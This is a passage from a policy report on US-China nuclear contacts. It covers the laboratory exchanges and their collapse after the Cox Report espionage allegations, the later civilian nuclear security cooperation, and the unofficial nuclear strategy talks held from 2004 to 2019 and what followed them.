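Prindle traces the programme to a July 1994 letter in which Robert Einhorn of the State Department asked for scientific contacts with China to support American policy. Hecker objects that "it wasn't quite that simple", because the letter followed more than a decade of visits. The Americans had willing partners because of those visits, though the letter better explains what the partners were allowed to do.

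### The demonstration near Beijing

The laboratory directors made a formal proposal in January 1995, and the academy accepted. The programme was small. At its peak it paid for the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each American laboratory, according to Di Capua, and each country covered its own costs.

At early workshops, the two sides looked for subjects that both governments would accept. In August 1997 scientists from Sandia and Los Alamos explained to their Chinese counterparts how American laboratories help to enforce export controls by advising on which goods need a licence, reviewing applications and training customs officers. Eighteen of the academy's staff travelled 28 hours from Mianyang to Beijing to attend. An academy representative said afterwards that its experts knew the critical technologies and that the Chinese government "has to listen to us".

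China's cabinet issued new rules on nuclear exports in the same week as the workshop. The workshop gave the weapons scientists a clearer idea of how they could help apply the rules, but the timing means it cannot have produced them. Prindle reports that the US embassy valued the meeting as its "only inroad" into the military part of China's nuclear establishment.

Chinese institutes also turned projects down. In 1996 the Americans proposed a joint study of seismic signals from mining, which would help test-ban monitors tell mine blasts from nuclear tests. The academy replied that this was not its job. The Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had run China's nuclear tests, feared the data would help foreigners work out the size of past explosions.

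The largest project was a demonstration of nuclear material security at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, about 45 kilometres south-west of Beijing. Hecker dates it to June 1998, but Di Capua gives 21 July, shortly after President Clinton's visit to Beijing. July is more likely, because Prindle, writing before the demonstration, also expected it that month.

The scientists fitted out a vault-like room that contained real nuclear material. The Chinese supplied instruments that measure uranium or plutonium inside a closed container from the radiation it gives off. The Americans supplied sensors to detect intruders, a computer that controlled entry and displayed alarms, and inventory software. The equipment could show who had entered the room and whether the material inside still matched the records. The audience consisted of Chinese government officials, managers of nuclear material and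 engineers. Scientists from the academy and the three American laboratories also wrote an introduction to the subject in English and Chinese.

The demonstration showed officials what a modern system could do, but it did not change how a working factory or weapons store guarded its material. Late in 1998 the joint steering committee chose three further projects, none of which went ahead. The first would have brought one of the techniques into use at a Chinese plant that made reactor fuel. The others were a seismic project with the Northwest Institute, which had become more interested since 1996, and talks on how inspectors might check a ban on producing bomb material.

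### What the Cox Report alleged

The House of Representatives set up the Cox committee in June 1998 to investigate American satellites launched on Chinese rockets. The committee extended its inquiry to the weapons laboratories in October and finished its classified report on 3 January 1999. The public version was released that May. Only about 35 of its 900 pages dealt with nuclear weapons, by one count in Johnston and colleagues, but those pages attracted most of the attention.

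The committee made four main charges about nuclear weapons:

- China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including every type then deployed on long-range missiles. The most advanced was the W-88, carried by Trident submarines.
- China had stolen design information on the neutron bomb in the late 1970s, and tested such a weapon in 1988.
- The stolen information had saved China years of work and brought its design knowledge "on a par with our own".
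- Chinese weapons scientists had used visits and exchanges with American laboratories to draw out information and to identify people worth recruiting.

The best public evidence was an official Chinese document that contained design information on the W-88. Someone approached the CIA outside China in 1995 and handed it over. The CIA later decided that Chinese intelligence had sent this person, for reasons that remain unclear, but its analysts still judged that the document contained American secrets.

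The committee also had evidence that some scientists had said too much. Peter Lee, a former Los Alamos researcher, pleaded guilty in 1997 to giving Chinese scientists classified information during a visit in 1985. In another case, which the committee did not date, an American scientist on a laboratory exchange in China came under pressure to solve a weapons problem. He offered an analogy and saw at once that his hosts had understood the hint.

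*The New York Times* reported in March 1999 that China had stolen secrets from Los Alamos. Two days later the government announced the dismissal of Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the laboratory. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. The newspaper later published a note admitting faults in its coverage.

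### The critics and the damage assessment

Panofsky wrote the nuclear chapter of the Stanford critique. He complained that the committee had not explained how much of the information was already public, whether China could use it without testing, or what difference it would make to American security. By his account, the United States had developed the W-88 by the late 1970s, so even a real theft would have involved old technology. He also corrected the committee's statement that no country had ever deployed a neutron bomb, since the United States had. John Spratt, a Democratic member of the committee, called the "on a par" claim "a reach", according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*.

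Panofsky's argument about testing is less convincing. He thought China could not field new warheads from stolen designs after it gave up testing in 1996, but the committee claimed that the stolen information had already helped with the tests of 1992 to 1996. China did use those tests to develop smaller warheads.

The American intelligence agencies made their own assessment, which weapons designers from the three laboratories helped to write. A panel of outside experts under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed it and agreed. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, released a summary in April 1999. According to the CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999), China had obtained classified nuclear weapons information by espionage, which had "probably accelerated" its work on future weapons by helping it avoid less promising designs. But the agencies saw no resulting modernisation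 of China's deployed forces.

The assessment could not separate the effect of espionage from that of conferences, publications, press leaks, declassified documents, talks with foreign scientists and China's own research. A senior official told the Los Angeles Times (1999) that it was not known how much China "got" from spying. The Chinese government rejected the entire charge, and called the neutron bomb accusation a "vicious slander" in *Sensational Lies* (1999), a text reposted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The assessment supports neither this denial nor the claim that stolen secrets explain China's progress.

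In the CIA's *Introductory Note from the Review Panel* (1999), Jeremiah's panel also asked for a separate assessment of contacts with Chinese and Russian weapons specialists. It warned against losing the benefits of those contacts, including those for safety and the control of weapons, while trying to protect secrets.

The lab-to-lab programme is hard to blame for the main thefts because its workshops began only in 1996. The alleged neutron bomb theft was in the late 1970s, Peter Lee's disclosure was in 1985, and the CIA received the W-88 document in 1995. Something could have leaked during earlier, looser visits, and the committee also alleged a theft in the mid-1990s that it could not describe in public. But it published no example of a secret that China obtained through the programme's joint projects.

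Di Capua adds that the laboratories had expected spying from the start. Counterintelligence officers checked the backgrounds of Chinese visitors and briefed American travellers before and after each trip. American delegations to China travelled as a group and brought their own interpreters. Chinese guests stayed out of the areas where classified work took place, except for courtesy calls on the director. These were serious precautions, but Di Capua worked on the programme and had a reason to present them favourably.

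### How the programme ended

Chinese institutes began to cancel meetings in February 1999, after the committee's main conclusions had become public. The Northwest Institute said that work on test ban verification would have to wait for a better time. The China Institute of Atomic Energy postponed a visit by American officials. Sha Zukang, the head of arms control at the Chinese Foreign Ministry, withdrew from a meeting at Sandia because he thought the presence of a Chinese official at a weapons laboratory would anger people further. This all happened before American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May, so the bombing did not cause the break, although it must have made the break harder to repair.

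The American accounts agree that the Chinese stopped the exchanges, but accusations from Washington had made the meetings almost impossible to hold. Hecker writes that Beijing ended all contact with the Department of Energy's laboratories for several years. He also reports that US agencies and Congress strongly discouraged contact, and he blames the Cox Report. The Chinese weapons scientists seem to have held Washington responsible. When Hecker asked Hu Side in January 2004 about resuming the exchanges, Hu wanted the Department of Energy to declare in writing that it was willing.

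The academy continued to discuss policy with some Americans after its technical work with government laboratories ended. It kept up its talks with the National Academies' committee, through the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control, and with John Lewis, a Stanford professor who had written a history of the Chinese bomb.

### The letter Washington would not write

Hu supported a restart and was particularly interested in joint work on possible terrorist threats to the 2008 Beijing Olympics. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons complex, had sent a letter late in 2003, but General Qian did not accept it. Qian wanted a letter stating that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial.

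Brooks got agreement within the Bush administration to call the cooperation legal, but officials would not call it beneficial because they still believed what the Cox Report had implied. After several attempts in 2005 and 2006, he told Hecker that the Chinese would just have to get over it.

Hu explained to Hecker why Qian would not give way. Most Chinese people knew little about their country's nuclear weapons programme, and many believed the reports that its success depended on theft. The scientists who had built the weapons were ridiculed, sometimes even by friends and relatives. In September 1999 the Chinese leadership honoured 23 of them at a ceremony in the Great Hall of the People. The accusation had also damaged Hu and Qian personally, so the wording of the letter mattered to their reputations. The Americans could not supply the wording they wanted without contradicting a unanimous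 congressional report.

Even a letter might not have revived much cooperation. Hu told Hecker that only about 100 of the academy's 20,000 employees worked on nuclear material security and related subjects. The academy's main task was to maintain China's warheads without testing, so it wanted to cooperate in basic science. Hecker favoured this and listed possible projects with the benefits and risks of each. But Washington had refused to approve such work in 1994, when relations between the laboratories were good, and was even less likely to approve it after a spying scandal.

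Barack Obama said as a candidate in 2008 that he supported resuming the laboratory exchanges, but his administration did not write the letter either. Hecker adds that his Chinese counterparts had explicit instructions not to use the term "lab-to-lab".

### What survived on the civilian side

A separate 1997 agreement on the peaceful uses of nuclear technology gave the Department of Energy and Chinese civilian agencies a way to keep cooperating without the weapons academy. In January 2004 the US energy secretary, Spencer Abraham, signed a further agreement with China to cooperate against nuclear terrorism.

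A second demonstration of nuclear material security followed in Beijing in 2005. Pregenzer (2011), a scientist at Sandia, describes in *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations* how specialists from both countries examined the physical protection of two facilities at the China Institute of Atomic Energy and built an outdoor site for testing sensors. The paper also lists workshops on judging threats, finding weak points in a facility's defences and guarding against dishonest employees.

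The clearest practical result was better protection of radioactive material before the 2008 Olympics. The two countries wanted to prevent a "dirty bomb", which uses an ordinary explosive to scatter radioactive material taken from a hospital or factory. Hecker reports that they improved protection at 11 facilities on eight sites, which together held seven million curies of radioactive material, and removed thousands of radioactive sources from 13 sites. (A curie is 37 billion radioactive decays per second.) Pregenzer counts only seven sites with better protection, perhaps because she includes only those near Olympic venues. Hecker partly credits Du Xiangwan, a former deputy head of the weapons academy, with whom Los Alamos had stayed in touch.

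The largest project was a nuclear security training centre in Beijing. Presidents Obama and Hu Jintao announced it in 2010 at a nuclear security summit in Washington, according to a Pacific Forum policy brief. Their governments signed a memorandum in January 2011, and the centre opened on 18 March 2016. It trains staff from China and other countries in the region, and has laboratories and areas for testing security equipment. Its designers based much of the test area on similar facilities at Sandia. The Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* page still listed the agreement as "Active" in September 2025.

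The centre is a lasting institution, level 3 on this report's scale. It has been open for more than ten years, and Hecker described it in 2026 as one of the most modern of its kind, so it has survived the sharp decline in relations after 2017. But two presidents and their energy agencies created it, and the scientists contributed earlier and less directly. They had trained Chinese specialists since 1984 and shown officials in 1998 what modern equipment could do. The institute that hosted the demonstration became the centre's main technical arm. China might have built the centre without the lab-to-lab programme, since civilian cooperation began before the programme and continued after it.

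### The Stanford workshops

After Hecker moved to Stanford University in 2005, he no longer represented a weapons laboratory, so he could meet Hu Side and other weapons scientists without the letter that Qian had demanded. From 2014 to 2020, Brandt and Hecker ran workshops with the academy's policy centre and other Chinese nuclear institutes, which they describe in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (2023). American foundations provided most of the funding, with early support from the US Naval Postgraduate School. China had restricted foreign travel by its specialists after 2013, so the group usually met at Stanford's centre at Peking University.

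The workshops began with nuclear smuggling, dirty bombs and nuclear forensics (tracing radioactive material to its source). In 2016 and 2017 the participants turned to exercises in which they worked through a terrorist attack step by step, and younger specialists took a larger part. They later discussed how inspectors might verify the dismantling of North Korea's nuclear programme. The organisers avoided most arguments over technology transfer by concentrating on how to analyse a threat and decide what a security system must do, and they left the hardware to each country.

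The workshops may have changed some minds. When Hecker first raised nuclear terrorism in 2004, his Chinese colleagues told him it was not a problem in China. Several visits, and discussion of the September 11 attacks and of material abandoned at a Soviet test site, persuaded them to take it more seriously. The Olympics also gave them a strong reason to do so, apart from the workshops.

Hecker also travelled to North Korea every year from 2004 to 2010 and discussed what he had seen with Chinese experts on the way home. These experts had no comparable access to North Korean facilities, but could assess his observations against the early years of their own programme. He briefed every US administration from George W. Bush's to Joe Biden's on his findings, but concedes that he had little effect on policy. The COVID-19 pandemic interrupted the workshops in 2020.

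### What each country gained

Hecker writes that American cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, because the civilian institutes passed on what they had learned to the military ones. But he also admits that the Americans do not know how much the military sites adopted, since they lost direct contact with them in 1999. The Olympic work and his own observations on some 40 visits strongly support the claim for civilian sites, but it remains a guess for the weapons sites, which hold the most dangerous material.

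American knowledge of the Chinese programme is easier to document. Before Agnew's visit no Westerner had been to Lop Nur. By 1994 Los Alamos scientists had toured the main weapons institutes, met their leaders and formed a view of how safe Chinese warheads were. Prindle describes the understanding gained from the later exchanges as unique. After 1999 the Americans had to follow the academy mostly through its publications, while it grew into a modern laboratory system with 23,000 staff.

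Hecker acknowledges that China gained from the exchanges too. He argues that Chinese visitors cared less about particular secrets than about how American laboratories recruit people, organise research and check computer models against experiments. The academy later rebuilt itself along similar lines, opening its own graduate school, which had 1,266 students in 2021, and large experimental facilities much like those at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Hecker offers this as an answer to the charge of theft, but it also means that open contact probably helped China's weapons programme in ways that rules about classified documents could not have prevented. He thinks Chinese scientists trained at American universities brought home much of this knowledge, so closing the lab-to-lab programme could not have stopped its transfer.

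Chinese weapons institutes also began working with Russian ones around 1992. In May 1993 a Russian team went to Mianyang to calibrate sensors that weapons scientists use to measure very high pressures in their experiments. According to Hecker, who draws on Russian publications and conversations with scientists in both countries, most of the work concerned science relevant to nuclear weapons. He found little sign that it covered the security of nuclear material, the main American interest. The cooperation was still under way in June 2020, when the academy's president sent medical supplies to two Russian weapons laboratories with a letter about their long friendship.

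Americans are arguing over such contacts again. In a recent report, *Containment Breach*, members of Congress accused the Department of Energy of allowing research partnerships that help China's military. Hecker thinks the report sounds "alarmingly like the Cox Report", and sees little political support in the United States for resuming work with Chinese nuclear scientists.

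## Why did fifteen years of nuclear strategy talks not lead to official ones?

From 2004 to 2019, American and Chinese scholars, officers and officials met in Beijing and Hawaii to discuss what each country's nuclear weapons were for, how many it needed and when it might use them. The US government paid for these Track 1.5 talks and hoped they would lead to official ones. China refused to hold official talks, mainly because it expected them to bring demands for information about its arsenal, which it kept secret so that an enemy could not be sure of destroying it. It also had less need for them because Chinese participants could hear the Americans explain their policy at the unofficial meetings. The two delegations came to understand each other's strategies much better, but there is little sign that either government changed its nuclear policy as a result.

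Participants wrote the main accounts. Yao Yunzhu worked at the Academy of Military Science for most of the period. Roberts attended most of the meetings and was the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear and missile defence policy from 2009 to 2013. *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020) is based mainly on the meeting reports. Gromoll is a retired State Department official.

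### How the talks began

Other unofficial talks on nuclear weapons were already under way. The National Academies' committee held meetings, and the State Department sponsored a conference in Monterey, California, from 1998 to 2016. Diplomats and technical experts from universities and think tanks met there, at what is now the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, to discuss arms control, disarmament and nonproliferation. The conference ran longer than the Beijing and Hawaii talks, but Yao considers those two series the most successful of the nuclear dialogues.

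The two governments had also tried to talk officially. Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed in 1997 to hold a high-level nuclear dialogue, but China proved reluctant. In 2002 Bates Gill, an American specialist on China, held an informal round table in Beijing that covered deterrence between the two countries. He and other participants then urged Washington to hold such meetings regularly.

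The Bush administration agreed. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, wanted each country to "demystify" itself to the other. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon agency that deals with weapons of mass destruction, spent about $5 million on the talks over 15 years, or about $230,000 for each of the 22 meetings. American think tanks and the Naval Postgraduate School organised the meetings with Chinese partners, mainly the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies.

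Half the meetings were in Beijing, where the Americans could also meet senior officers and diplomats. The Hawaii meetings were less formal, with more academics and more time for concepts and exercises.

### From written papers to crisis exercises

At the first Beijing meeting, in April 2004, the 29 participants presented papers and answered questions, and the Chinese mostly kept to prepared positions. Santoro and Gromoll estimate that it took three to five years before the regular participants trusted each other enough to go further. By the late 2000s, members of the Chinese delegation were openly disagreeing with one another.

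After 2009 the Beijing meetings grew to more than 80 people. The Chinese delegation included officers from the general staff, diplomats, weapons scientists from the China Academy of Engineering Physics and officials from the Commerce Ministry. The Americans sent officials from the Defense, State and Energy departments, and retired four-star commanders.

The Second Artillery, China's missile force, was reluctant to meet foreigners and stayed away from the early meetings. Its officers first came as observers and sat against the back wall, but later they joined the table and presented papers. None came to the final Hawaii meeting in 2019, when relations were deteriorating.

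The organisers also introduced tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments in an imagined crisis. The Chinese participants had at first vetoed any discussion of how a crisis might escalate. They became more willing to discuss it when the exercises used invented countries, or India and Pakistan, because nobody then had to reveal national plans.

An exercise about the collapse of North Korea was more awkward. When asked at a critical point what China would do, the Chinese players asked what the United States would recommend. They explained later that Beijing would have problems if North Korea learned of such discussions. But they also indicated that any American intervention would need limited aims, as in the 1991 Gulf War, and should not try to change the regime.

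The participants also uncovered a dangerous disagreement about satellites. Some Chinese experts thought that destroying American satellites would calm a conflict, because US forces depend on them and would have to back down. The Americans answered that such an attack would make the conflict worse and might justify a nuclear response, which the Chinese seemed to find incredible. Correcting this belief could matter a great deal in a war if the correction reached the officers who plan attacks on satellites, but Santoro and Gromoll do not say whether it did.

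### When did the talks start to fail?

Yao and Roberts each divide the series into three phases, but they explain its decline differently.

Yao calls the years up to 2009 an exploring phase, with few participants and a narrow agenda. The "thriving" phase that followed was due in large part to Barack Obama's presidency. He supported nuclear disarmament, and his administration gave more attention to Chinese concerns. She dates the start of the decline to 2017, when Donald Trump took office and almost all official dialogues stopped.

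In what Roberts calls the familiarisation phase, the two delegations explained existing policies and worked on a common vocabulary. In the exploratory phase, they described debates within their own countries and took up new subjects, such as space and cyber weapons. In the last phase, the talks lost momentum. Roberts does not say exactly when this happened, but he noticed the limits of the talks as early as 2009, the first year of the period Yao considers the best. By then the participants had compiled a long list of misperceptions and found that leaders did not seem interested in correcting them.

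If Yao is right, the talks might have gone further in a better political climate. But China also refused official talks throughout the Obama years, when relations were much better, which supports Roberts's view. Trump's election better explains why the unofficial meetings became hard to hold.

Roberts also blames the way the talks were run. Newcomers needed to hear the basic arguments, so parts of the meetings became repetitive. In the middle years the Pentagon agency paid for new analysis between meetings, which gave participants something fresh to discuss, but it did not keep this up.

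### Why China did not believe the missile defence assurance

The Americans learned from the talks on missile defence, but what they learned made little difference. The United States had built a system to shoot down small numbers of long-range missiles. American officials told China that it "is not pointed at China". They said it was meant for countries such as North Korea and could not stop the large attacks that Russia and China could launch.

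Chinese experts thought this assurance missed the point, because China did not plan a large attack. They reasoned as follows:

1. China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so an enemy could strike before it did.
2. The enemy might destroy most of China's missiles, using nuclear weapons or accurate conventional ones.
3. China would have to retaliate with the few missiles that survived.
4. A defence that can stop only a few missiles might therefore be enough to stop China's retaliation.

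In an invented example, China has 50 missiles that can reach the United States, and each has a one-in-five chance of getting past the defence, independently of the others. If China fired all 50, at least one would almost certainly get through. If an American strike had already destroyed 45, the chance that at least one of the remaining five got through would be about 67 per cent. With only two left, it would be 36 per cent. The defence would therefore be almost useless against a Chinese first strike but quite effective against retaliation.

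Whether even 36 per cent is enough to deter an attack depends on how cautious the attacker is. Chinese experts argued about this in front of the Americans. Some thought it was enough for American leaders to fear that one warhead might arrive, but others wanted China to be able to deliver thousands.

The Americans pointed to North Korea's missile tests and to the technical limits of their defences. The Chinese replied that the United States could quickly expand or improve them. They were especially worried about THAAD, a regional missile defence system that the United States placed in South Korea, because its powerful radar might give early warning of Chinese launches.

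As Roberts acknowledges, these arguments did not change the American assurances, and US policy then moved further from what China wanted. Congress deleted the word "limited" from the law on national missile defence, and in 2019 Trump set the goal of destroying any missile launched at the United States from anywhere. In January 2025 he announced plans for much stronger defences, called Golden Dome, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

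### What the Americans learned about China's nuclear debates

China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, which many Americans had treated as propaganda, also looked different after several years of talks. In 2008, Chinese participants revealed that their leaders had considered dropping the promise or attaching conditions to it, because American weapons were putting pressure on China's small force, but had decided to keep it. The leaders had also decided to improve the quality of the force before adding many more weapons, since a large increase would not fit with China's claim to be rising peacefully.

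Yao reports that the American delegation eventually stopped questioning whether the policy was genuine but still doubted that the promise would hold in an extreme crisis. Some Chinese participants also said China might not be able to keep its promise if conventional attacks were destroying its nuclear missiles.

The Chinese participants learned to distinguish between a country that refuses to rule out using nuclear weapons first and one that plans to do so. According to Yao, they also learned that America's allies had strongly opposed a change in US policy because they rely on American nuclear protection. But some participants still equated the American position with a policy of first use.

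### Why Beijing refused official talks

President George W. Bush proposed official talks to President Hu Jintao at a summit in 2006. He wanted to invite the commander of China's missile force, General Jing Zhiyuan, to meet his American counterpart. The two defence ministries held one session for experts at the Pentagon in April 2008. They agreed to meet again, but China suspended military contacts later that year after the United States decided to sell arms to Taiwan, and the second session never took place.

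The Obama administration tried again, inviting Chinese officials to comment before it published its 2010 review of nuclear policy and offering an official briefing afterwards. China declined both offers. By 2013 the administration had waited two years for a reply to its invitation to a regular dialogue on "strategic stability". American experts use this term for conditions in which neither country has a reason to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis or to start an arms race. Chinese experts often meant something broader, including how the United States would accommodate China's rise.

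Prospects for official talks seemed to improve after Obama met Xi Jinping at Sunnylands in California in June 2013. Several Chinese experts said they would advise their government to accept, and the organisers of the unofficial talks were ready to draft an agenda. Beijing still refused, even though, according to Roberts, China's experts had apparently all advised it to accept.

Chinese participants gave several reasons over the years:

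- **Secrecy.** China was the weaker power and did not want to reveal how many weapons it had or planned to build. An attacker who does not know the number cannot be sure of destroying them all.
- **Status of the relationship.** They feared that formal nuclear talks would make China and the United States look like Cold War enemies.
- **Unequal arsenals.** They saw little sense in discussing a balance when the United States had many times more weapons.
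- **No clear agenda.** At a meeting of about 80 people in Beijing in February 2015, they complained that they did not know which subjects official talks would cover, according to Pacific Forum's *US-China Strategic Nuclear Relations*.
- **No need.** They argued that the unofficial talks already worked well, and some doubted that official ones could go into as much depth.

Secrecy was probably the most important reason. The Americans wanted official talks partly to make China more open about its forces, so they were asking for what China was least willing to give. Some American participants in 2015 were sympathetic to starting with limited openness. One also admitted that the US government needed to prepare better in case China agreed.

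The last reason on the list was awkward for the organisers because the success of their unofficial talks had become an argument against official ones. China lost little by refusing official talks, because the 2010 nuclear review was public and American officials attended the unofficial meetings in a private capacity. Beijing turned down Washington's offer of an official technical briefing on THAAD, but Chinese participants heard a briefing at the unofficial talks and asked detailed questions.

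History also made the Chinese suspicious. China has often seen arms control as a way for the superpowers to hold it back, according to Lawfare, an American online publication on national security. By the time the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty took effect in practice, the United States had carried out 1,050 nuclear tests and China only 45. In the unofficial talks, Chinese experts also cited the collapse of the lab-to-lab programme. They argued that trust had to begin with national leaders, because without that trust, cooperation among specialists could do more harm than good.

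China's conditions for joining arms control also changed. In 1982 it asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing and producing nuclear weapons and to cut their arsenals by half. In 1988 it asked for further "drastic reductions". By 1995 it also wanted the United States and Russia to give up missile defences and join a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. After that, Chinese officials said only that they would join when conditions were "ripe", and would not explain what this meant.

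The United States gave China little reason to change its mind. Chinese participants wanted Washington to accept "mutual vulnerability", meaning that each country could hit the other with nuclear weapons even after an attack. Senior Americans at the talks called this an objective fact, but said no president could declare it publicly because of opposition in Congress and from allies such as Japan. Some American policymakers also feared that Communist Party leaders would read such a declaration as weakness.

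In the volume that Roberts edited, Li Bin, who had worked in one of China's weapons institutes, proposed that the United States promise not to undermine China's ability to retaliate and that China promise in return not to seek as many weapons as the United States. This would have addressed each government's main fear, but neither adopted it.

### The end of the series

In 2018 the United States imposed sanctions on the Chinese military's equipment department and its head. China postponed that year's Beijing meeting in response. The Hawaii meetings went ahead in 2018 and 2019, but fewer senior Chinese officers came. The American organisers gave their Chinese partners until March 2020 to arrange another meeting in Beijing. The Chinese partners did not arrange one, and the Pentagon agency formally ended the series.

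The Americans said that their Chinese partners were slow to respond, that senior Chinese participation had declined and that the talks had not led to official ones. They also argued that China's growing and secretive arsenal now required official talks. Roberts adds that officials in Washington felt they were learning less from each meeting, and that the agency wanted to spend its money on talks with allies. The officials also wanted to carry out their threat to stop the unofficial talks, so that Beijing would not treat them as a permanent substitute.

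The threat did not work. The two governments held no official meeting on nuclear arms control until November 2023, and in the meantime the United States lost a regular way to question Chinese officers.

At an online review in September 2020, Chinese experts argued that the talks were valuable in themselves and that the Americans had ended something useful by making an unrealistic demand for official ones. They said their leaders benefited from having people who could explain American policy. This is a reasonable defence of the talks, but it also confirms the American complaint that China was content to keep things as they were.

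Taking part had become riskier by then. Yao reports that Chinese participants had trouble getting US visas, that several were harassed at American airports, and that those who entered the country faced new security restrictions. They worried about their personal safety and became less keen to come. At the 2020 review, participants from both countries said that taking part in such talks could damage a career.

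Li Bin asked for political assurance that nuclear dialogues were "legal and mutually beneficial". Fifteen years earlier, General Qian had wanted almost the same statement about the laboratory exchanges, and the US government had refused to give it.

### Were the talks a success?

Roberts considers the series a success that exceeded his expectations. He lists ten gains and four disappointments, which the following table condenses.

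| Gains | Disappointments |
|---|---|
| Americans learned the reasoning behind China's strategy and which organisations influence it | No official talks |
| Chinese experts learned the reasoning behind American strategy | No shared view of what could lead to a nuclear crisis or how to prevent one |
| The participants found and challenged misperceptions, and agreed on some issues | No shared idea of what a better military relationship would look like |
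| Americans tested a few proposals, and experts advised both governments | Many useful subjects left unexplored |
| New officials learned the subject quickly, and younger experts joined a group with a shared vocabulary | |

Most of the gains were in shared understanding, the lowest level on this report's scale. The talks also led to a joint text, a study that American and Chinese experts published in 2012. Roberts names no Chinese decision that the experts changed, and their failure to win approval for official talks suggests that they had limited influence.

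Some Americans thought China had gained more from the talks, including the ability to criticise US policy more effectively. Santoro and Gromoll disagree. They concede that the Americans provided more information, but argue that most of it was already public, while China's was difficult to get elsewhere. This is a fair point, though Santoro also wanted to persuade both governments to fund new talks.

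Two years later, Santoro was more critical. He wrote that participants had spent most of their time explaining national positions and had rarely tried to solve problems, except in some tabletop exercises. He recommended joint studies by American and Chinese authors, and chairs who would keep the discussion on possible solutions. He also doubted that friendly contacts among experts could do much on their own, because such contacts between Americans and Russians had neither prevented nor limited the collapse of relations between their governments.

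In the volume that Roberts edited, Lewis Dunn, a former US ambassador who took part in the talks, gives an example of what went wrong. American and Chinese experts each presented an analysis of how US missile defences affected China's ability to retaliate. A joint study could then have shown exactly where their assumptions differed, but they never did one. Dunn also complains that the participants returned to the same grievances instead of building on what they had agreed at the previous meeting.

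### What happened after 2019

Unofficial contacts never stopped completely. A smaller group of academics and policy analysts met in Beijing in autumn 2019, and a few online meetings took place during the pandemic. In March 2024 American and Chinese experts met in Shanghai. Reuters reported that the Chinese participants said China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan, because they were convinced it could win a conventional war there. The July 2025 meeting with the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences lasted five days, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026).

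Official talks were held in November 2023, but China broke them off in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan, as it had done with earlier talks in 2008. Such sales had rarely delayed the unofficial meetings for long. Nothing on the public record links the 2023 talks to the Beijing and Hawaii series, which had ended more than three years earlier.

Contacts between the governments increased in 2026. In September, American officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that their quiet discussions with Beijing also covered China's growing arsenal, according to the Arms Control Association. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that the Trump administration wanted each country to visit the other's nuclear sites. These visits would be an official version of the earlier American trips to Lop Nur.

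On 26 September the two governments agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", in the words of Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to build a constructive relationship of strategic stability* (2026). The phrase applies strategic stability to the whole relationship, which is closer to how Chinese experts had used the term in the unofficial talks than to the narrow American meaning, but the wording alone does not show that it came from those experts.

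China kept its conditions for arms control talks vague. According to Sputnik's *中国驻美使馆：对与美讨论军控持开放态度，但需美方创造条件* (2026), a Russian state media report, China's embassy in Washington said on 15 October that consultations were possible if the United States created the right conditions, particularly by respecting China's key interests.

A month later Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin announced their three-way dialogue on nuclear risks. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives no date, agenda or level for it. Santoro and Gromoll had suggested in 2020 that Beijing might find it easier to compromise in a negotiation that included Russia than to give in to American pressure alone. The Arms Control Association noticed that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China takes part in arms control.

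The argument over who was to blame for the earlier failure continues. In July 2026 *Arms Control Today*, the journal of the Arms Control Association, published the Chinese case that Washington criticises China for refusing to talk but never took Chinese concerns seriously. That is an overstatement, because American officials spent years listening to those concerns and offered briefings that China declined. But Roberts's own account supports the weaker claim that the United States heard the concerns and did not act on them. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, describes a nuclear relationship that increasingly depends on widening gaps in perception, which the talks of 2004 to 2019 had tried to narrow.

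### China's new missiles and the experts' influence

Independent analysts estimated that China had about 190 nuclear warheads in 2013 and about 350 by the early 2020s. In 2021 they found hundreds of new missile silos under construction. China has also added submarines and aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons, and in July 2026 it tested a missile over the Pacific, only its third such test.

For years, Chinese participants told the Americans that China preferred quality to quantity and would not race to match the American arsenal. China is no longer acting on that preference, but it still has far fewer weapons than the United States, so the claim that it would not race to match the American arsenal may yet prove true.

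The experts did not decide how many missiles to build. They may not have known about the plans, or they may have known and kept quiet. They may also have described the policy accurately before China's leaders changed it. Roberts cites speeches from 2016 and 2017 in which Xi promised a great rise in strategic capabilities, which makes a later change plausible.

The talks did give some warning of China's nuclear buildup. Chinese participants repeatedly said that China would respond to stronger American missile defences and could afford an arms race if it had to. At the Beijing meeting in autumn 2019, they said that American military activity near China's coast could lead to "quantitative adjustments" in Chinese forces. An attentive listener could have expected a larger arsenal, but not such rapid growth.

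The build-up may eventually weaken China's main objection to official talks. Chinese experts used to say that Russia could safely be open about its weapons because it had as many as the United States, while China needed secrecy because it was weak. With several hundred more missiles, China has less to fear from having its weapons counted. Xi did not mention the old condition in November 2026, which is consistent with such a change, but a single omission is weak evidence.

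## What have the biosecurity dialogues produced?

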